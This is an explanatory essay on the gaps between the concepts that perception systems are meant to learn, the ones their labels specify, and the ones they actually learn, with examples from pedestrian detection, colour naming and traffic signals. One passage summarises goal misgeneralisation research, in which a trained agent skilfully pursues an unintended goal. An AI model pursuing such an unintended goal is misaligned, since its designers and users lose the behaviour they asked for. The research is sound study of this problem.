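# Specification gaps in learned perception: when a system's concept differs from the one intended

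## Intended, specified and implemented concepts

A perception system is software that turns sensor output into a description of the world. It might locate a pedestrian or identify a red traffic light in a camera image, or detect a collapsed lung in an X-ray. Engineers today build most such systems by supervised learning. They collect many images, pay people to mark the pedestrians in them, and use a training procedure to adjust the parameters of a neural network until its output matches the marks, rather than writing out how to recognise a pedestrian. The finished network then runs on unmarked images.

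The *intended concept* is the set of things that the people responsible for a system want it to pick out, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specified concept* is the set picked out by what they provide, such as definitions, annotation rules that tell labellers what to mark, labels and tests. The *implemented concept* is the set of inputs to which the trained network gives the label. The *specification gap* is the difference between the intended and specified concepts, and the *implementation gap* is the difference between the specified and implemented concepts. The *total gap* is the difference between the intended and implemented concepts, and it is the one that causes harm. For example, a detector that fits its rules perfectly will still miss a person on a crossing if the rules left that person out.

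The problem of specification is older than machine learning. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. It compares failures of specification with the story of King Midas and with principal–agent problems in economics, where one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ.

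### From an intention to a trained function

Suppose a car maker wants its vehicles to brake for people on the road. Its engineers first write annotation rules, such as drawing a box round every pedestrian above a certain size and ignoring posters and reflections. Labellers apply the rules to recorded images. Training fits a function to the labelled images, and a test on held-out images yields an error rate. Once deployed, the function processes images of new streets, weather and clothes. Part of the intended concept can be lost at each of these steps.

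*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) sets out the steps as a "perception triangle", whose corners are the concept, real-world situations and sensor data. One side links the concept to situations. It defines "pedestrian" by the people in real streets who count as pedestrians. Another side runs from situations to data, through the camera or radar. Perception is the third side, from the data back to the concept, and it has to reconstruct from sensor data the link that people made between the concept and real situations.

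Supervised learning splits the triangle in two, one for development and one for operation. The development triangle contains a necessarily incomplete set of situations, the data recorded in them, and the labels. In the operation triangle, the situations are whatever the vehicle encounters, and the trained model takes the place of the labellers.

Czarnecki and Salay list seven factors that make the output uncertain. The first is conceptual uncertainty, which arises because people may interpret the definition of a concept differently. For example, they describe a pedestrian as a person in the road who is neither a rider nor the occupant of a vehicle, which leaves unclear whether someone in a wheelchair counts. Conceptual uncertainty also affects two of the other factors, because developers who are unsure of the concept cannot tell which situations their data must cover, and labellers who interpret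 it differently label the same image differently. The remaining factors are how much the scene reveals (given distance, darkness and objects in the way), the sensor, what the model has learned, and whether operation resembles training.

The two authors propose measuring conceptual uncertainty through expert review or statistics of disagreement among labellers. Disagreement statistics can reveal vague rules, but they miss rules that are clear and wrong, because labellers agree when they follow them. If the instructions tell labellers to leave out wheelchair users, careful labellers will all do so, and the statistics will show little disagreement even though the labels are wrong.

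### Three circles

*Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (Stellet et al., 2019) describes losses of this kind for automated driving as a whole as "deductive gaps" between required, specified and implemented behaviour, and traces them to violated assumptions. The accompanying diagram has three overlapping circles, one for each kind of behaviour. Where all three overlap, the system does what people need and the documents demand. A test against the specification misjudges behaviour in two of the other regions. One contains behaviour that engineers specified and implemented but nobody required, so the system passes its tests while doing the wrong thing. The other contains behaviour that people required and the system shows, but only by luck, because no document demands it.

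Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, the longer work behind this picture, add a warning about the tests themselves. Engineers typically derive their tests from the same simplified model of the world on which they built the system. A false assumption then sits in both, and the test passes. Poddey and colleagues call the result a misleading argument and consider it much worse than having no evidence. (Their vocabulary runs differently from the one here: "intended" in their text means explicitly stated, "aimed" means what people actually meant, and their "specification gap" is closer to the total gap.)

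They also observe that each stage of development starts only from the output of the stage before, so later stages cannot restore what an earlier one dropped. Developers have to go back to the stage where the loss occurred to fix it. If the annotation rules leave out wheelchair users, a larger network or ten times as many images labelled under the same rules will bring them back only by accident.

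In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and two fellow engineers at Bosch apply the circles to neural networks. Intention and specification differ because nobody can fully describe the *operational design domain*, the conditions (places, weather, times, road types) in which a system is designed to work. One can list an intersection's contents, lighting, colours and textures, but at the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite. The engineers do not see this as purely a defect, since people turn to neural networks for exactly the tasks they cannot specify in detail. A complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels would make training unnecessary.

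The implementation can also differ from the specification, because the training data, network architecture and loss function (the formula that scores errors during training) constrain the network but do not fully determine it. Testing is the natural remedy, but it also relies on finite data, so it will miss some unwanted properties.

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm from systems that work without any fault but whose design falls short. *Risk Management Core* (2023) reports that the standard divides such shortfalls into specification insufficiencies and performance insufficiencies, which correspond roughly to the specification gap and the implementation gap. The paper also reports that the standard gives general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding specification insufficiencies. The second kind is harder to find because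 engineers can count performance errors against the labels they already have, but have to ask people what they wanted to find errors in the rules for those labels.

### Rules, lists and examples

The essay *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* distinguishes three ways to define a concept for someone. An intensional definition states a condition in terms of other concepts, such as "bachelors are unmarried males". An extensional definition lists the concept's members, as in a list of European Union countries. An ostensive definition consists of pointing at examples, from which the hearer has to generalise. Most children learn what a dog is this way.

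A perception project uses all of these kinds of definition, and they are easy to confuse. Annotation rules are intensional. The labelled training set looks like an extensional definition, but it lists members only among recorded images, and the detector has to work on new ones. Training therefore has to use the list ostensively, as a set of examples. The network learns only from how the labellers applied the rules. In an ordinary detection dataset, anything a labeller leaves without a box also serves as an example of what is not a pedestrian, unless the rules provide for regions that training should ignore. Without such a provision, a rule to skip wheelchair users trains the network to reject them.

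Labelled examples, however accurate, cannot settle a concept if they leave some cases unlabelled. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible descriptions of an object. If labellers mark 500 of these without a mistake, each of the other 524 can still be in or out, so 2^524 different concepts agree with every label. A camera image has millions of values, and labellers see only a tiny fraction of the possible images. Which concept a system learns must therefore depend on something besides the examples.

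The essay imagines someone who grew up where all dogs were small and black and nothing else of that size was black. The test "small and black" identifies dogs there without error, but in a wider world it accepts black rocks and rejects white poodles. The essay calls such a test a *distinction*, meaning that it separates members from non-members in one environment but may fail in another. Plato supposedly defined humans as featherless bipeds, then added broad flat nails to the definition after Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man. Plato could tell that the chicken was not human because he had a concept of humans separate from his definition and could check the definition against it. A network trained only on labels has no separate concept against which to check what it has learned.

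People also learn from finitely many examples, yet they mostly agree on which animals are dogs. According to the essay, this is because they fit a new concept into others they already have. A child seeing a dog for the first time already knows that animals move, persist from one day to the next and look different from behind. The openness is therefore a matter of degree, and related knowledge or more varied examples reduce it. The order in which someone encounters new cases can also matter. Someone who first extends "small black dog" to a world with wolves and Saint Bernards might include the wolves, then extend that wider concept to all animals, and end up with a different set from someone who met all the animals at once. One commenter on the essay found the general point plausible but the dog example less so, which seems fair.

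The intended concept can change while the rules stay the same. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) describe nearly all human concepts as collections of correlated features. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain accompanied it. Heart transplants broke the correlation, and a system that still used the old definition would count each operation as a death. Electric scooters caused a similar problem for street perception. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets contain no scooter riders, so a detector would generally class them as pedestrians.

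### Underspecification, shortcuts and goals

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual formal account of how a network can go wrong on new inputs. Training selects a function f_θ, with parameters θ, from a large family by its score on the training data. Two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well on that data but give functions that differ on later data. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on the model's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others.

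*Underspecification* occurs when the available tests cannot distinguish between candidate models that behave differently elsewhere. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). Abrecht and colleagues apply the idea to driving, where two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions but have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. For example, one pedestrian detector might fail on people with umbrellas and another on people lying down, but if the test images contain neither, both get the same score.

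*Shortcut learning* is more specific: the network relies on a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. Drawing on *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Müller and Klausing contrast it with overfitting in *When more precision is worse* (2026). An overfitted network uses irrelevant features in addition to the relevant ones, for instance after too much training, whereas a network that has learned a shortcut uses an irrelevant feature instead of the relevant one, commonly because the two occur together in the dataset. Image classifiers have failed to recognise cows on a beach and identified sheep where there was only green grass. Franklin and colleagues imagine wolves photographed on snow and foxes on grass, where the simplest rule for separating them is whether the background is white or green.

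Every label in these examples may be correct. The annotation rules specify "cow" and the labellers marked cows, so the fault lies in the implementation gap. An ordinary test will not reveal it, because the test set comes from the same source and also shows cows on pasture.

People who inspect such a system may also miss that its concept differs from the intended one. Müller and Klausing showed 59 participants images of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict ("dangerous" or "not dangerous") and five more images that supposedly activated the AI in the same way. If a feature stayed constant across the five, the AI presumably relied on it. Participants rated the AI higher when the person's distance from the tracks stayed constant than when it varied (60.1 against 48.5 on a 100-point scale), and they reacted similarly to the person's direction and action. The background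 was irrelevant to the danger, so a good classifier would not rely on it, but the ratings hardly differed between a constant background (55.0) and a varied one (53.6). Forty participants showed a difference of less than five points, 14 preferred the constant background, and only 5 preferred the varied one.

The participants had learned beforehand from an instruction video that too much similarity raises doubts about robustness. They came from a university's participant pool and judged a simulated AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about professional auditors. It does suggest that a shortcut won't be obvious to everyone who looks.

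Shah and colleagues mainly study a different problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not want, even though the feedback during training was correct. In their running example, an agent in a simulated 3D world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and trains alongside an expert bot that demonstrates the order. When the researchers substitute a bot that takes a wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully and is penalised repeatedly. When they instead turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. Both are failures to generalise, but Shah and colleagues count only the first as goal misgeneralisation, because the stuck agent pursues no coherent goal.

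Their definition of a goal is loose enough to cause some confusion. It requires only that an observer can view the behaviour as performing some task well, even if the system has no inner representation of a goal. By that definition, one could say that the white-against-green classifier has the goal of telling snow from grass, but this seems to add little. A pedestrian detector labels images and takes no steps to bring anything about, so the useful question is which things it labels as pedestrians. If any part of the vehicle pursues a goal, it is the part that plans and acts.

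### Measuring the gaps

Let I, S and M be the intended, specified and implemented sets within some fixed collection of N cases, for instance all the objects in a batch of street images that a detector might report. Define the gap between two sets as the share of cases that belong to one but not the other:

gap(A, B) = |A △ B| / N

Here A △ B, the symmetric difference, contains the cases that are in exactly one of A and B. The total gap then obeys a simple bound:

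gap(I, M) ≤ gap(I, S) + gap(S, M)

To see why, consider a case on which I and M differ. If S agrees with I, then S differs from M and the case counts towards the implementation gap. If S disagrees with I, the case counts towards the specification gap. Each case on the left therefore appears at least once on the right. The right side can be larger because two errors can cancel: the rules may be wrong about a case while the system departs from them and gives the intended answer. Such a case counts twice on the right and not at all on the left. If c is the share of such cases, the exact relation is gap(I, M) = gap(I, S) + gap(S, M) − 2c.

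Now suppose the images contain 100 people, and the makers intend the detector to find all of them. The annotation rules leave out 5 wheelchair users. The trained detector finds 93 of the other 95 people, 1 of the wheelchair users, and 2 shop mannequins.

| Cases | Number | Error against the labels? | Error against the intention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people, found | 93 | no | no |
| Other people, missed | 2 | yes | yes |
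| Wheelchair users, found | 1 | yes | no |
| Wheelchair users, missed | 4 | no | yes |
| Mannequins, reported as people | 2 | yes | yes |
| Total errors | | 5 | 8 |

The specification gap and the implementation gap are 5 cases each, so the total gap can be at most 10. It is 8, because the one wheelchair user whom the detector found counts in both of those gaps but not in the total. With N = 1,000, the specification, implementation and total gaps would be 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.8%.

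An ordinary test report compares the detector with the labels and so shows 5 errors. One of them is the correct detection of a wheelchair user, which the report lists as a false positive (a detection of something outside the concept). A conscientious engineer might therefore train the detector to stop making it. If the engineers removed all 5 errors, the implementation gap would be zero and the total gap would fall from 8 to 5. The total gap would then consist of 5 missed wheelchair users (false negatives), one more than before the change.

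The error counts depend on where the cases come from. Suppose the same detector is used on a street beside a rehabilitation clinic, where 20 people in 100 use wheelchairs. If its rates stay about the same, it finds 4 of those 20, 78 of the other 80, and again 2 mannequins. Errors against the labels rise from 5 to 8, while errors against the intention rise from 8 to 20.

The measure also counts all cases equally. Abrecht and colleagues criticise ordinary evaluation for this, because a nearby pedestrian usually matters more to a car than a distant one, and mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Weighting each case by severity can fix this, and the inequality still holds as long as no weight is negative.

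The sets themselves are harder to determine. Anyone with access to the detector can find M by running it. S is definite only where the annotation rules settle the case, and elsewhere one has to ask what a careful labeller would have done. I depends on people's judgements, which differ. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, point out that passengers could expect an automated vehicle to stop for pedestrians only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians could expect it to slow down early. Anyone reporting a figure for the total gap therefore needs to say whose intention it refers to. Poddey and colleagues argue that nobody can completely express the purpose of a system in an open environment. The gap can still be estimated by having people judge a sample of cases afresh, without seeing the annotation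 rules, and comparing their judgements with the detector's output.

### Five levels of abstraction

*Abstraction* here means the degree to which membership in a concept depends on things the sensor does not measure, such as function, law, context or intention. Concepts can be roughly ordered into five levels of abstraction, though some sit between levels. This is a working order, not an established scale.

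1. A measurable property, such as a colour. The camera records quantities close to the ones that decide the matter.
2. An object made to be recognised, such as a traffic light or a stop sign. Someone chose its shape and colours so that people would know it at a glance. CSET uses the traffic light as its example of a thing that designers can describe precisely without much trouble.
3. An everyday category, such as a dog or a pedestrian. Nobody designed the members to look alike, and usage draws the border, not a document.
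4. A situation defined by law or professional practice, such as a right of way or a medical finding.
5. An intention or a threat, such as a person's plan to step into the road or to hurt someone.

The fourth level draws on sources that a camera cannot record, such as court rulings. Salem, Haber and colleagues (2022), in *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, try to turn part of the German traffic code into formal rules, which requires the concept of a pedestrian who is "recognisably" crossing. The code does not directly specify what conditions such a pedestrian has to meet, and they suggest that experts could consult court rulings. In another of their examples, developers decide that a vehicle may cross a solid lane marking when its own lane is blocked, and they justify this as an emergency. Courts or ethics councils may have to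 determine later whether that justification was legitimate, so whether a manoeuvre counts as a "justified crossing of a solid line" may still be undecided when the vehicle has to act.

Whether a person has a particular intention depends on their state of mind. The 2024 paper by Salem and colleagues quotes a definition that ties every driving manoeuvre to an intention and describes the manoeuvre as only partly observable from outside. The "danger" in Müller and Klausing's railway images lies between the levels because it depends both on the combination of distance, direction and action, which an image can show, and on what the person does next.

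If two cases produce the same sensor data but only one belongs to the concept, any function of those data gives both the same label and is wrong about one of them. Better training cannot remove this limit. For example, a photograph of a man at the kerb can look the same whether he means to wait or to walk. A longer recording or another sensor may separate the two cases, but a bigger network using the same photograph will not. This gives some reason to expect wider gaps at the higher levels, though it is not conclusive. An abstract concept may have a visible sign that almost always accompanies it where the system is used, and people may disagree about where even a concept as plain as red turns into orange.

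## Colour names: the simplest concepts

Red and blue belong to the lowest of the five levels of abstraction, so if the total gap is small for any concept, it should be small for these.

### A region of colour space

Engineers can specify a colour as a region in a measured colour space. A common choice, CIELAB, gives each colour three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. Equal distances in the space look roughly equally different to people. The simplest distance between two colours is

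ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

and a ΔE of about 1 is often taken as the smallest difference a viewer can notice under controlled conditions. Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, turn this distance into a definition of colour names. They take central points from a standard dictionary of colours, and a measured colour gets the name of the nearest one. "Red" is then an exact set, much as standards for signal lamps give exact limits for the light a lamp may emit.

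The dictionary, ISCC-NBS, has entries such as "very dark red" and "pale yellowish pink", so anyone who wants only the everyday names has to merge them. *Learning Color Names for Real-World Applications* (van de Weijer, Schmid and colleagues, 2009) merged 267 such entries into eleven names, putting eleven violets under purple and six olives under green. Measuring a colour cannot settle whether olive is a kind of green, because that depends on how people use the word. There is also no agreed standard to consult. *Toward a Universal Color Naming System* (2026) proposes one with 280 colours, made by clustering 19,555 named samples from 20 sources.

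### Where people agree

Researchers study how people use colour names by showing them standard colour chips. In the best-known study, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked speakers of different languages to pick the best examples of their colour terms from a board of about 330 chips. They studied *basic* terms, which apply to many kinds of object, do not fall under another colour term, and have a meaning on which most speakers agree. According to van de Weijer and colleagues, the basic categories recur across languages, but their number ranges from two in some Aboriginal languages to twelve in Russian. English has eleven: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow.

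People agree most about the centres of these categories. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) compares models with human data for only 111 of the 330 chips, the saturated and typical ones on which people agree most. A single name fits less well near the borders, and some studies let people divide a chip between names. Ten people did this for 387 chips in one of the datasets that van de Weijer and colleagues use, and six people did it for 1,014 chips in another. Their answers give the probability of each name for a chip, which falls as the chip gets further from that name's best examples. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), which reviews this tradition and later work on the World Color Survey, describes human colour categories as graded and unequal in size.

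A fixed list of terms also restricts what people can answer. Nathan Moroney and Randall Munroe, the author of the web comic *xkcd*, set up large online surveys to avoid this restriction, as *Learning Colour Representations of Search Queries* (2020) recounts. Researchers still use a set of 957 colours from Munroe's survey.

The intended concept "red" includes central shades that almost everyone calls red and borderline shades that may have no correct label. If six people in ten call a patch red and four call it orange, some of them will disagree with whichever label the system gives.

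### Learning colour names from the web

Van de Weijer and colleagues doubted that names given to colour chips on a grey background, under a known light source, would apply to ordinary photographs, so they tried to learn the eleven colour names from web images instead.

The researchers searched Google Images for queries such as "red+color" and collected 250 images per name. The search engine relied on filenames and the surrounding text, so almost 20% of the images did not contain the colour, and in many others it filled only a few per cent of the picture. They cropped each image to 70% of its width and height, removed background pixels that matched the colour at the border, and converted the rest to CIELAB. They divided the space into 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 cells and counted how many pixels of each image fell into each cell.

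Nothing in these data marks which pixels of a "red" image are the red ones. The program has to infer it by comparing images, with a method from text analysis called probabilistic latent semantic analysis. It treats every image as a mixture of colour names:

p(w | d) = Σ_z p(w | z) · p(z | d)

Here w is a cell of colour space, d is an image, and z is one of the eleven names. The first factor, p(w | z), is the probability that a name such as "red" produces a given colour, and it is the same for all images. The second, p(z | d), is the share of each name in one image. The program starts with a guess at both, works out which name probably produced each pixel, uses the result to improve the guess, and repeats. It also assigns dark reds from shadows and pinkish reds from highlights to "red", because they occur on the same objects as other reds.

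The standard method ignores the search term, so the researchers added two constraints. For an image found under "red", the program starts by assuming that red is more common in it than the other names. The second constraint penalises secondary peaks, because the probability of "red" should fall away in every direction from a single peak in colour space. For a new pixel, the program gives each name a probability proportional to p(w | z). The results fit in a lookup table from RGB values to eleven probabilities. *NamedCurves* (2024), a method for enhancing photographs, still uses the technique.

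To score the table against human naming, the researchers collected a test set of 440 eBay photographs of cars, shoes, dresses and pottery whose sellers had named the colour. They outlined by hand the area each name described, then measured the share of pixels inside it to which the table assigned the same name.

| Method | Pixels given the seller's colour name |
|---|---|
| Best of three methods trained on chips | 66.6% |
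| Web images, standard analysis | 67.3% |
| Web images, with the two constraints | 70.6% |
| The same, using the whole outlined area | 83.4% |

The last method estimates which colour names are common in the outlined area, then favours those names when labelling each pixel. This helps with glints and shadows, which count as errors here unless they get the object's colour name.

The best chip-based method made more errors than the constrained web method, and almost 70% of the extra errors came from giving a colour to black, white and grey things. In one photograph it called part of the road green. A person in a laboratory who calls a faintly greenish patch green is right, but in a street photograph the same colour values usually come from grey asphalt and some stray light. The chips and the photographs therefore specify different concepts for the same colour names.

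### One pixel, two names

People mostly name the colour of a surface and discount the light that falls on it, an ability called *colour constancy*. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a white wall, which looks white to people even as the lighting changes its shade. A camera records the surface and the light together. In a simplified model with three colour channels,

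pixel value = light × reflectance

for each channel, where reflectance is the fraction of the light that the surface sends back.

Suppose a camera is set for daylight and photographs four cards. Let daylight be (1, 1, 1) in red, green and blue, and let a warm household bulb be (1, 0.4, 0.1). The last column gives the values in an ordinary image file, which stores brightness on a curved scale from 0 to 255.

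| Card | Reflectance | Light | Product | Stored pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.08, 0.20, 0.80 | bulb | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Dark grey | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | daylight | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 80, 80, 80 |
| White | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | bulb | 0.80, 0.32, 0.08 | 231, 153, 80 |
| Orange | 0.80, 0.32, 0.08 | daylight | 0.80, 0.32, 0.08 | 231, 153, 80 |

The blue card under the bulb and the grey card in daylight produce the same pixel, so any rule that names pixels one at a time must get at least one of them wrong. Software that knew the light could divide it out. Dividing (0.80, 0.32, 0.08) by (1, 0.4, 0.1), for example, gives back the white card. But the photograph does not record the light separately. With n different surfaces under one unknown light, there are 3n measurements and 3n + 3 unknowns, so the software has to add an assumption, such as that the brightest thing in view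 is white. That assumption fails for a picture of only orange cards.

### What vision-language models call colours

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its makers do not normally give it a definition of red, so it has to learn what the word means from its training data.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed the 330 chips to six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a one-word name for each. On the 111 typical chips, the models agreed with people 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of two computational models of human naming, and agreement fell to between 64% and 83%. They then showed the models the 957 survey colours, asking about each one 100 times and allowing free answers. Some models gave consistent names, but others varied between repetitions. Qwen2.5 had 14 names that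 it gave to some colour in at least half of the repetitions, but only 2 that it gave to some colour every time. The models had 21 colour terms in common in English, 13 in Spanish and only 6 or 7 in French.

Changing the light makes the task harder. Yue and colleagues rendered eight patches under five lights, from 2,700 kelvin (about as warm as a household bulb) to 9,000 kelvin (bluish), and showed them to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, a model gave a patch its most frequent name in 68% to 85% of the renderings. These figures overstate the models' colour constancy, because a model that calls almost every warm-looking patch "brown" also scores well. At 6,500 kelvin, which is close to daylight, no model matched the nearest-centre definition on more than three of the eight patches, and nearly all of them missed yellow, purple and brown. The definition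 may be partly at fault, since so many models missed the same patches, and the researchers had no human answers to check it against. People might also do badly, because a patch shown alone gives no clue to the light.

The same benchmark tests this more directly by having models estimate the colour temperature of the light on a standard chart of 24 patches. The three closed models had average errors of 715 to 1,056 kelvin, and the five open ones 1,358 to 2,133. One open model answered 5,500 kelvin for all 27 images. When the researchers replaced the familiar chart with random colours, GPT-5.4's error rose from 715 to 1,417 kelvin, which suggests that it had partly relied on recognising the chart. Claude Opus 4.7 improved when the chart was replaced. Sun and colleagues tested 153 older models on colour-constancy questions and found a mean accuracy of 59%, with larger models tending to do better.

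Naming an object's colour also depends on how much of the object must be red before it counts as red. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, filled line drawings with colour to varying degrees and asked 173 people and five models what colour the object was. When a fifth of the object was coloured, about 70% of people's answers were still "white". At the same level, the models named the colour for most objects if it was the object's usual one, such as red for an apple. When the drawing contained no colour, four of the five models still named the usual colour in 15% to 25% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and the people never did this.

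When asked in advance what share of an object must be red for the object to count as red, people said 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points. In practice, they started calling objects red at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a surface is coloured. If an engineer wrote the 60% threshold into an annotation rule and had software count the pixels, the rule would exclude many objects that the same people call red.

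In a colour illusion, a patch appears to have a different colour from the one it has. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that open models with up to 26 billion parameters answered 27% to 48% of colour-illusion questions correctly, and that removing the colour from the images could improve accuracy. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew new versions of 25 illusions, some of them colour illusions, and varied the question. He tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended reasoning on and off. The models gave the illusory answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases when he asked for the physical fact, and in 71% to 89% when he told them the truth and asked how the picture looked "even so".

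That wording invites an illusory answer, so Watanabe also counted only the answers that named one side of the picture and checked whether they followed the illusion when he reversed it. For colour contrast, in which the surroundings change how a patch looks, the answers followed the illusion every time in three of the four settings. In the fourth, Haiku without reasoning almost always chose the opposite side. Watanabe tested no people and only one developer's models, and he notes that the models may simply have learned how people describe such figures. Even so, a specification that asks only for "the colour" leaves open which of his two questions the system should answer.

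### Red rectangles and cyan circles

A system can also learn colour when its makers wanted something else. Suppose someone wants a classifier to tell rectangles from circles and trains it only on red rectangles and cyan circles. Shape and colour can combine in four ways, and the training data covers only two of them. Four classifiers therefore fit the data perfectly. One uses shape and another uses colour. A third answers "rectangle" only when the object is both red and rectangular, and a fourth answers "rectangle" when the object is red, rectangular or both. Telling all four apart requires testing both a cyan rectangle and a red circle.

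There is good reason to expect the network to classify by colour. Pure red is (255, 0, 0) and pure cyan is (0, 255, 255), so a single pixel from the object is enough to separate the classes. To recognise a rectangle, the network has to find edges and relate them across the image.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found a related effect in small image generators trained on circles of two colours and two sizes. The more a property changed the pixels, the sooner the generator learned it. It learned colour faster when the contrast between red and blue was stronger, and size faster when the difference in size was larger. In a version with three properties, the generator learned background colour first, then size, and object colour last. The models generated 32 × 32-pixel images, so the evidence about classifiers is indirect.

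The remedy is to colour the training shapes at random so that colour no longer predicts the label, but someone has to think of doing this.

### Vagueness, sensing and learning

The eBay scores allow a rough division of one method's errors by cause. Naming pixels one at a time left 29.4% of them wrong. Using the whole outlined area reduced this by 12.8 points, probably mostly by correcting sensing errors, since shadows and highlights change a pixel's colour but not the surface's. Changes in learning helped less. Web images with the standard analysis gained 0.7 points over the best chips, and the two constraints added another 3.3. The remaining 16.6% includes vague cases, such as a dress that one seller calls blue and another purple, but nobody has measured how many. The division also favours the whole-area method, because people had drawn the outlines it used.

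Plain colour chips have no shadows or mixed lighting, so most of the remaining disagreement with human naming comes from the vagueness of colour words and from how the models learned. Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested six models on the same 330 chips, and agreement with one of the two models of human naming ranged from 64% to 82%. The words were equally vague for all six, so vagueness cannot explain the 18-percentage-point gap between the worst and the best. Most of that gap presumably comes from differences in how the models learned.

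Errors about the light can matter more than vagueness. Vagueness mostly affects colours near a border, where people would accept either name, but an error about the light can move a colour from the centre of one category to another, as when the blue card came out grey. Controlling the lighting will therefore usually improve a colour-sorting machine more than refining its definition of blue.

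## Traffic lights and school-bus signals

A traffic light produces its own light, so it avoids most of the lighting problem that made a blue card appear grey. The law also gives each colour a meaning, so the total gap should be small. The colour is fairly easy to recognise, and most of the documented failures have other causes.

### The colour of a lamp

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) recommends limits for signal colours on roads, on railways, at sea and in the air. Its *Colours of Light Signals* presents the limits as a compromise between how well people recognise the colour, how far away they can see it and how precisely manufacturers can make it. Countries may adopt narrower limits.

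Engineers write such limits in chromaticity coordinates, which describe a colour without its brightness. An instrument measures three quantities, X, Y and Z, by weighting the light at each wavelength according to human colour vision. The coordinates are then

x = X / (X + Y + Z) and y = Y / (X + Y + Z)

Red light has a high x, green light a high y, and blue light a low value of both.

In the United States, road agencies buy signals to specifications from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional body. ITE's *LED Traffic Signals* lists the current ones, which set minimum performance for lamps in service. The institute's 2005 specification for round LED signals has these limits:

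| Lamp | Limits |
|---|---|
| Red | y between 0.290 and 0.308; y ≥ 0.953 − 0.947x |
| Yellow | y ≥ 0.972 − 0.976x; y ≥ 0.235 + 0.300x; y ≤ 0.151 + 0.556x |
| Green | x ≤ 0.150; y ≥ 0.422 − 0.278x; y ≤ 0.655 − 0.831x |

The remaining side of each region is the boundary formed by the purest spectral colours, since no light can lie beyond it. A lamp at x = 0.70 and y = 0.30 passes as red. An orange lamp at x = 0.62 and y = 0.37 passes as neither red nor yellow, because its y is too high for red and below the 0.421 minimum for yellow at that x.

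The highest y allowed for red is 0.308 and the lowest for yellow is about 0.408, so no compliant lamp falls between the two. Manufacturers don't make signals in the borderline shades that people name differently. The limit on x for green similarly excludes yellowish greens, which drivers with red-green colour blindness could confuse with yellow.

A camera records the lamp less exactly than a laboratory instrument does. A bright lamp can overload the sensor, so its centre looks white with a coloured rim. Many LED lamps also pulse too fast for people to notice, and a very short exposure can fall between pulses, when the lamp is dark. Engineers can reduce both problems by adjusting the exposure and combining several frames, without changing the definition of red.

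### From a red lamp to a duty to stop

Brake lights, shop signs and level crossings also show red. Before software can conclude that a car must stop at a red traffic light, it has to establish five things:

must stop = red AND a traffic signal AND working normally AND facing this lane AND in force now

Software needs more than a signal's colour to work out what a driver must do. It has to recognise when a signal is dark or flashing instead of working normally. In the United States, a flashing red generally means the same as a stop sign. The software also has to match signals to lanes, because a driver at a wide junction may see a red arrow for the left-turn lane beside a green disc for the lanes going straight on. A police officer waving traffic through can override a signal even if it is lit and correctly aimed.

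"Traffic light" belongs to the second of the five levels of abstraction, while "a red light that applies to this car now" is closer to the fourth because it depends on lane markings, the planned route and the law.

### What labellers record and what a map adds

Traffic-light datasets differ in how much they record about each signal. In the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, each signal in the test images is labelled with a box and a state (red, yellow, green or off). The DriveU Traffic Light Dataset, recorded in German cities, adds the symbol on the lens, the direction the signal faces and whether it is relevant to the recording car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a dataset of recorded traffic in which the state is assigned to a lane instead of a lamp, with separate values for arrows and flashing signals.

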